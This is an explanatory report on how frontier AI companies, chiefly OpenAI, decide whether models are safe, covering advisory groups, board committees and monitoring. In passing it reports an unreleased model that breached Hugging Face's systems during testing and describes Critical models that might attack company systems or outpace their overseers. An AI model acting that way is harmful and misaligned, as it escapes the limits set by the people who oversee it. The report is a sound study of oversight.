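# Safety decisions inside frontier AI companies: separate review or shared responsibility

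## Who decides whether a model is safe

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company trains, uses or sells a new model, somebody has to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe. A person might misuse the model, for example to build a biological weapon, or the model might act against its makers' intentions. Governments have started to write laws about this, but it is still mostly people inside the company who make the judgement. They may have built the model themselves or had no part in building it.

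Written rules for deciding whether a model is safe are only a few years old. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

Many of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for testing models for severe risks, sets two thresholds in each area of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without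 human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Deciding whether a model is safe takes human judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with score levels fixed in advance, but the finding also reflects what the company calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Because people make these judgments, it matters who employs them and what they stand to lose.

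### One model's path through the company

The earliest decision is whether to start training, which is hard to judge because there is no model to test yet. The company has to rely on forecasts, results from the previous model and an assessment of whether its security is ready. Published procedures for this decision are limited. OpenAI applies its framework mainly to deployments, and commits to picking a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts point to severe risk before release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company-wide policy for catastrophic risks, the chief executive decides on development plans together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

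When a test during training gives a worrying result, the staff who run evaluations supply the evidence, often with outside experts. OpenAI reached this point in August 2026 with a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. That was enough, even without proof that the model had it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

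Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra's results and a separate security incident had led the company to pause reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. OpenAI did not say which person or committee had ordered the pause.

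A company's staff may use a model well before customers see it. This internal deployment can be extensive. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering. A model used this way works close to the company's own code and computers.

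Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that large-scale internal use of a model can pose risk when the model is very good at AI research, and extended its safety case reviews to cover such use. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google's current framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before high-risk internal use of such models, but not before further development. Google does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the governance section as thin and the whole framework as reliant on internal judgement.

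Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review process before internal deployment. The public may hear later, because Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed.

Release is the most formal decision of the lot. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, it goes like this:

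1. Staff run the automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper study first, such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to break the model.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff set out in a Safeguards Report how harm could come about, which safeguard covers each route, how well each one works and how much risk remains.
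4. The SAG recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these steps may change.

Anthropic puts less weight on individual launches. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and the riskiest internal ones. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial interest in the company. The board and the Trust must approve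 the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At Google, a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind approves model releases, and applications built on the models go through their own launch reviews (Google, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the usual response when something goes wrong during training or after release. First, an automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist raises the alarm. Staff then judge how severe the event is, and a response team contains it and looks for the root cause. Finally, the company works out whether it must report the matter to the authorities.

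Some alarms require a decision before a committee could meet. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary in training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people on call therefore have the power to stop the work, and some of them belong to the research teams doing it.

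In the slower procedures, technical staff provide the evidence and the chief executive usually makes the final decision. When Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with safety and security progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release, so a group that only gives advice does not have one. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which cannot "filibuster".

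### Three designs

In separate review, people who do not answer to a model's developers judge whether the model is safe. These reviewers might work in another division, on a board committee or outside the company.

The alternative is an integrated design, in which the organisation that builds the model also does the safety work, under the same leaders. This design has two main forms. In the first, embedded safety specialists work in research or product teams and report to those teams' leaders. In the second, called a shared-principle model, one written set of safety rules binds every team and a small office checks that they comply. Unlike embedding, which relies on the right specialist being present, shared rules are meant to hold even in teams that have no safety specialist.

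No large company relies entirely on separate review or entirely on shared responsibility. OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026, but it still has an advisory group and, above that, a board committee with power over releases. Anthropic's RSP is the clearest shared-principle document in the industry, but it also provides for outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve. It is more useful to ask which design governs a particular decision than to label a whole company.

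### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Titles are a poor guide to who decides whether a model is safe, because a "safety board" may have no power while a lone engineer has a good deal. The answers to five questions give a better picture of how an arrangement works.

A reviewer's reporting line matters because it is the chain of managers who set their work, pay and promotion and can dismiss them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the head of the model team is in a different position from one whose bonus depends on the board, even if they run the same tests.

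In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's reasoning on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who work only from a company's own report can test its argument much better than they can test the facts it relies on.

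Safety reviewers can change more if they get involved early. A reviewer who joins a week before launch can ask for a stronger filter or a delay, but it is too late to change how the model was trained.

A group's decision rights, meaning what it can stop, may differ from stage to stage. For example, it might be able to block a release but have no say over internal use.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. It can therefore remove a member who makes trouble by letting the term expire, without firing them.

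The table gives the typical answers for each design. Any given company may depart from them.

| | Separate review | Embedded safety staff | Shared-principle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do reviewers report to? | Managers outside the development team, or the board | The leader of the team they advise | Team leaders for most staff; top management or the board for the compliance office |
| What can they see? | Often only what developers hand over | Most of the daily work | Their own team's work; the office sees reports and complaints |
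| When do they enter? | Often at a checkpoint, late | From the design stage | The rules apply throughout; formal checks come at intervals |
| What can they stop? | Whatever their decision rights cover, which may be nothing | Small things, by persuasion | Whatever the rules forbid, if the office can enforce them |
| Who can remove them? | Whoever appointed them, unless they have protection | The leader whose model they judge | Team leaders; top management or the board for the office |

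### The case for separate review

Developers have spent months on a model, may have shares that rise if it sells, and face competitors who are about to launch theirs. If they decide whether the model is safe, they are judging their own work when they are under pressure to release it. Even honest developers can still misjudge the risk, because much of the evidence is ambiguous. A tired team that wants to ship will tend to conclude that there is no clear sign of danger, where an outsider would conclude that danger can't be ruled out.

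*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) gives the most developed version of the argument, using the US Federal Reserve as its model. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank is funded by interest from its own securities, so a president cannot easily pressure it to stimulate the economy before an election. Caputo wants to protect safety teams in a similar way, through limits on dismissal, appointments that the board must ratify, and funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

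Caputo also identifies a problem in OpenAI's design. The chief executive picks the people who review safety, and the board depends on those same people to learn whether anything is wrong. The board can therefore have the formal power to intervene but never learn of a reason to use it. He was writing about an earlier version of the Preparedness Framework, but under the 2025 version leadership still appoints the reviewers to one-year terms.

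The analogy to the Federal Reserve is imperfect because Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law, whereas a company can usually take back the independence it grants its reviewers. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary. He also acknowledges that safety teams with real power create friction and use money that could otherwise go toward delivering AI's benefits.

### The case for integration

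An independent reviewer may still not know what a model can do. Finding out takes skill, and the result depends on the tester's tools, settings and prompts. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A weak test can make a model seem safer than it is. The people most likely to run a strong test are those who trained the model and have seen it behave strangely.

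Integration also lets safety staff make changes while a model is still being trained. In August 2026 OpenAI described applying its main alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) across more stages of training, including improvements to the reward models that score its behaviour. A reviewer who comes in only at release can't do that. Monitoring a model during training also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power spent running models) being monitored. Research leaders have to plan for that, and they are more likely to do so if safety is part of their job.

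If a separate department signs off on every model, developers can come to see their task as getting past that department. Anthropic's answer is to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on them, and it tries not to weaken the goals merely because it is falling behind. It calls the roadmap a "forcing function" for work that needs several parts of the company to cooperate, sometimes at the expense of commercial priorities. This is Anthropic's own account of what it intends, but the problem it describes is real, because no safety office can do this work alone.

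The disagreement is over whether it is more likely that reviewers inside the team will see a danger but find it hard to object, or that reviewers outside it, who may be freer to object, will never see the danger. A company could try to avoid both failures by having a reviewer work with the training team every day while the board sets that person's pay and protects the job. This would fix the incentives but do less about correlated error, the tendency of two checks to miss the same problem because they share information, assumptions or incentives. After a year of working beside the developers, the reviewer may well have picked up their blind spots along with their knowledge.

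## An internal review group that advises executives

After staff at OpenAI test a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the executive who decides whether to launch it. The group's powers come from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and a few phrases in it determine how much influence the group's advice has.

### Who sits on the group and what it controls

"OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group can still give an answer. OpenAI expects the chair's job to rotate, and says one-year terms are meant to keep some continuity while bringing in fresh views. The terms may do that, but the office the SAG advises still chooses all its members.

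The framework does not bar SAG members from also working on the model under review, so the group provides separate review only if leadership chooses members who don't report to the model's developers.

The SAG also makes some decisions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which are accounts of how a dangerous ability could lead to mass harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can ask for deeper testing and bring in outside experts to comment on the evidence. These powers all concern what OpenAI studies, and they don't let the group decide whether to launch a model.

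### From test scores to a recommendation

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the SAG starts by reading the Capabilities Report, which relies heavily on automated tests because OpenAI now improves models often, sometimes without a major new training run. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools.

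Some test results are easy to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test that used bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, still below the level that would have suggested High ability at AI self-improvement.

The cybersecurity results were less clear. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in trials lasting many hours. No formula can turn results like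 these into a finding, so someone has to decide which tests to rely on.

The SAG can ask for a deeper study, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive", but this is slower and more expensive than automated testing. The group may clear a model without one if the automated scores stay low, so a weak automated test can keep a model from being studied further.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the Safeguards Report that follows must include any notable limitations in its evidence. The SAG can then recommend release, a different kind of release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but its options don't include a plain "do not release". OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This approach is reasonable for a company whose business is releasing models, but it leaves a member who thinks no available safeguard would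 be enough without an obvious recommendation to make.

The judgement also depends on what other companies do. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

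### Urgent cases and disagreements

The chief executive also has the final say on whether to accept any remaining risk. If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report while the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no deadline for the fast-track process, and leadership doesn't have to wait for the result.

The framework has no procedure for disagreements among executives. If the head of research wants to launch and the head of safety doesn't, they have no vote and no appeal to a neutral person, because the framework recognises only one decision-maker below the board. It also doesn't require a chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice to write down why or to tell the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for reports and review decisions, but an override does not automatically trigger a review.

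Employees can find out somewhat more than the public. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and staff can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for a deployment, but the framework does not promise to publish the SAG's advice.

### High and Critical

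OpenAI applies the framework only to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The table gives simplified thresholds and the safeguards that High ability requires.

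| Area | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Strong security; protection against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many hardened systems alone, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
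| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Strong security |

The rule that halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards applies in all three areas.

The timing differs because of where the danger is expected to come from. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen does little harm while only trusted staff can use it. The danger grows when outsiders get access, so safeguards against misuse can wait until release. But someone could steal the model before then, so security rules also apply to High models during development.

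A Critical model is already dangerous during development. It might attack the company's own computers or speed up AI research so much that the people overseeing it can't keep up, and an insider could misuse it. Safeguards added only at launch would not prevent any of these harms during development.

That distinction is sensible, but events in 2026 weakened the case for it. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model was not Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical. So a model without that designation had already harmed an outside company during testing, when the framework treats models below Critical as comparatively safe.

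### An imaginary High model

A hypothetical general-purpose model called Heron scores above the preset warning level on several of OpenAI's automated biology tests, which cover the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. The SAG doubts that good test answers would help a novice in practice, so it asks for a deep dive. Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with Heron and some with only the tools that existed in 2021, the framework's baseline. Those with Heron do much better, and the SAG finds that Heron is High.

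Training continues, and Heron's files must already have strong protection against theft, but OpenAI's staff can use the model at work before the safeguards for customers are ready. If Heron had been High in cybersecurity instead, OpenAI would have needed protection against the model's misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

The Safeguards Report then describes how a customer could misuse Heron. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen. A customer might get round the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed for that purpose, so a separate system monitors for dangerous conversations. Testers find a jailbreak that works one time in five, and the monitoring system takes six hours to flag it. The SAG judges the safeguards inadequate. It recommends delaying the launch until the monitoring system responds within minutes. It also recommends not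 letting customers retrain the model, since retraining could remove the refusals.

Suppose a competitor is launching next week. The chief executive can take all of this advice, accept the retraining but skip the delay, or decide that the original safeguards were good enough and launch on schedule. All three choices follow OpenAI's procedure. The SAG's reasoning stays on file, where the SSC can ask for it, and the board can reverse the decision if it learns of it.

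### Which version is in force

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but it still appears to be using the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced Astra's designation as Critical on September 1, linked to that version. In late September, the company was still developing a way to codify safety documentation for training, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

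In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the old categories and levels. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first released model to be rated High in AI self-improvement.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but events did not happen in that order. The appendix on safeguards describes a High standard but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI therefore had to work out what would be good enough for a Critical model while it was preparing one for launch, and the SAG was judging Astra without a published standard.

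OpenAI's practice now goes further than the text. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alignment tests that an Astra-class model must pass before staff can use it internally. A period of restricted use follows. OpenAI also now believes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and release.

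The framework was weakest on internal use, and these additions are stricter there. But a practice described in a blog post is easier to drop than a rule in the framework, because the SAG must at least review changes to the framework.

It has also become less clear who gathers the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The SAG's limited independence is of little use if the reports it receives contain little evidence.

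### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind splits this work between councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of much more capable systems and recommends safeguards. The February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework named both as bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The 2026 framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

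A council whose approval is required has more formal power than a group that only comments on plans. Google and OpenAI are still hard to compare in practice, because Google's reports on its Gemini models describe internal review only in outline. OpenAI has at least published who can overrule its reviewers. Google's councils also consist of insiders, so the power to approve plans would not by itself make them independent.

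### How a launch can bypass review

Both arrangements depend on models reaching the reviewers. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before public release.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that colleagues believed the tests used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the tests, then acknowledged that some tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

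OpenAI's own directors did not initially know about the missed approval either. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that they learned of it when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in the meeting.

The second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. This is a second-hand account of private conversations, and a misunderstanding is possible. OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the directors' brief removal of Altman in November 2023 to a breakdown in trust,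 not to concerns about product safety.

The India tests are the better-established case, since Microsoft eventually conceded the main point. They are also the more worrying case, because they suggest that a formal approval right isn't enough. The joint board was supposed to approve releases, but the tests ran without its approval.

The current framework partly addresses the GPT-4 Turbo problem by having the SAG decide whether an unclear case needs review, but somebody still has to notice that the case is unclear and bring it to the group. The framework applies to an updated model only if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers, so a modern equivalent of GPT-4 Turbo might skip a new review without breaking the rules.

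### What advice can and cannot do

Advice can change a launch when the chief executive is undecided or hasn't noticed a problem, which is probably often the case. Staff who know that senior colleagues will read their report have a reason to fix weak safeguards before writing it. The SAG can also send them back for better evidence, which takes time even without a formal delay.

It is harder to tell whether the SAG matters when the chief executive has already decided to launch. For Astra, OpenAI reports that the internal Safeguards Report informed both the SAG's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. They could have agreed because the SAG influenced leadership or because it went along with what leadership wanted. A case in which they disagreed would be more useful evidence, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing one.

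The vague standard also weakens the group, because an adviser who can point to a broken rule is in a stronger position than one who can only report being less confident than the executive in charge. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The critique does call the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor.

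OpenAI could strengthen the SAG by requiring the chief executive to send the SSC written reasons before launch whenever a decision departs from the group's advice. The chief executive would keep the final say, but the directors would no longer have to learn about these decisions by chance.

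## A board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a small group of directors who can hold back a model even after the chief executive has approved it. This power is a decision right, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) lacks. The SSC also lacked one when OpenAI created it.

### From advisers to overseers

The committee OpenAI set up in May 2024 could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. The other five members were employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine original members were therefore Altman or people who worked for him. The committee first had to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes, which several of its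 members ran.

Among other changes, the committee recommended making itself more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced that the SSC would become an oversight committee of the board. Altman and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman's removal appeared to answer concerns about conflicts of interest.

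The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. However, OpenAI said the committee would exercise this power "along with the full board", where Altman still had a seat, and did not explain whether the committee could act alone. A board resolution from the day before the announcement sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

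OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had grounds to object. Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. After they intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Taylor praised the resulting structure and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in talks with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

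The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. At the time of the deal in October 2025, its stake of about 26% in the business was worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

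Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors must set aside that balancing on safety and security issues and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The company had to write this duty into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware secured nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

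A director who thinks a model is unsafe therefore can't cite OpenAI's lost sales as a reason to launch it, but could still argue that launching serves the mission, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not explained publicly which issues it counts as such. Lobbying against a safety law might fall outside the rule even if it affected the mission a good deal.

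The California agreement requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that grants the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under the agreement, the committee can also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. So the SSC may still stop the release of a model that the SAG finds is below the High threshold.

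The committee has more control if launches need its approval than if it can only halt them, because a launch that doesn't need approval goes ahead unless the committee finds out and objects in time. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends.

The published terms mention halting a release but not training or internal use. The committee also oversees development, and its approval right may well cover training and internal use too. If it doesn't, the gap is serious, because a model can cause harm before release, as the unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 did.

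In the previous section's example, the chief executive could launch the imaginary model Heron on schedule, against the SAG's advice to wait for faster monitoring. Under the agreements, the SSC could now insist on the faster monitoring if it learned of the disagreement, and OpenAI Group's directors could not cite a competitor's sales as a reason to resist.

The agreements also limit how far the two boards can overlap. The SSC's chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group, though he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director must also not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

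OpenAI would find it difficult to take back the committee's powers. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. But the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's directors can choose to give up.

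### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the power to request a delay until OpenAI put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

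Kolter gave a fuller answer in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over its turn towards profit. Musk lost and planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes from the trial transcript. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

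This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects launches. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what it wanted OpenAI to fix, or whether OpenAI fixed it. They also don't know how many releases it let through unchanged, or whether the two requests came before or after the 2025 agreements.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee only asked for delays executives were ready to accept. An extra week of testing for a minor model and an extra month for a flagship model with a competitor about to launch would both count as formal delays, but only the flagship delay would show much about the committee's independence.

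Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when OpenAI restructured. He said there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence, but only a case in which the committee blocked a launch the business wanted would show that Weissman was wrong.

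The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. They suggest that a launch waits for the committee's final review, which is how an approval right would work in practice. If so, the committee can delay a model by asking a good question, without accusing anyone of recklessness, though someone still has to know which question to ask.

The public learned all this only because Musk sued. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, in the annual public report that the agreements require. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep discussions about an unreleased model confidential, but much less reason once the model is on sale.

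### Time, staff and information

The committee's members have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that part-time directors alone could not realistically oversee a company of that size. It called for full-time staff and consulting experts. One of its signatories, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the policy nonprofit Encode, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

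Ten months later, Calvin and his co-authors found no public evidence that it had. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but the ones it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive. The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to give the Foundation staff and resources. However, the support contract is private, and the committee may have help that nobody has announced.

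On paper, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the employees, models and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors could get it more. Borrowed employees would solve only part of the problem, though, because they would still report up to the managers whose work the committee is checking.

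Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified in the Musk case. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this description left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to deny that duty. Even so, a committee that gets all its technical help from the company can do little to check whether the company is ensuring safety.

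The committee also depends on the company for information. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs it on the safety tests for major releases. Kolter has the right to see what OpenAI Group's directors see, but that doesn't help if executives keep something from both boards. The same right would not have helped OpenAI's directors learn any sooner about the unapproved GPT-4 tests in India.

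The committee has other sources of information. OpenAI promised in 2024 that representatives of its safety and security teams would talk to the committee regularly, and the California agreement gives the Foundation access to the company's employees. People can also write to the committee, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

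Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well these channels worked in the summer of 2026, because the company has not disclosed whether the committee heard about earlier failures to contain its models before the Hugging Face breach. As of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI about his view of the company's approach to safety and got no reply.

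### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven known directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The table combines OpenAI's announcements about the SSC with the business ties that Not For Private Gain listed shortly before Christiano's appointment.

| Foundation director | On OpenAI Group's board? | On the SSC? | Business ties to OpenAI or its market |
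|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Yes, as chair | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
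| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
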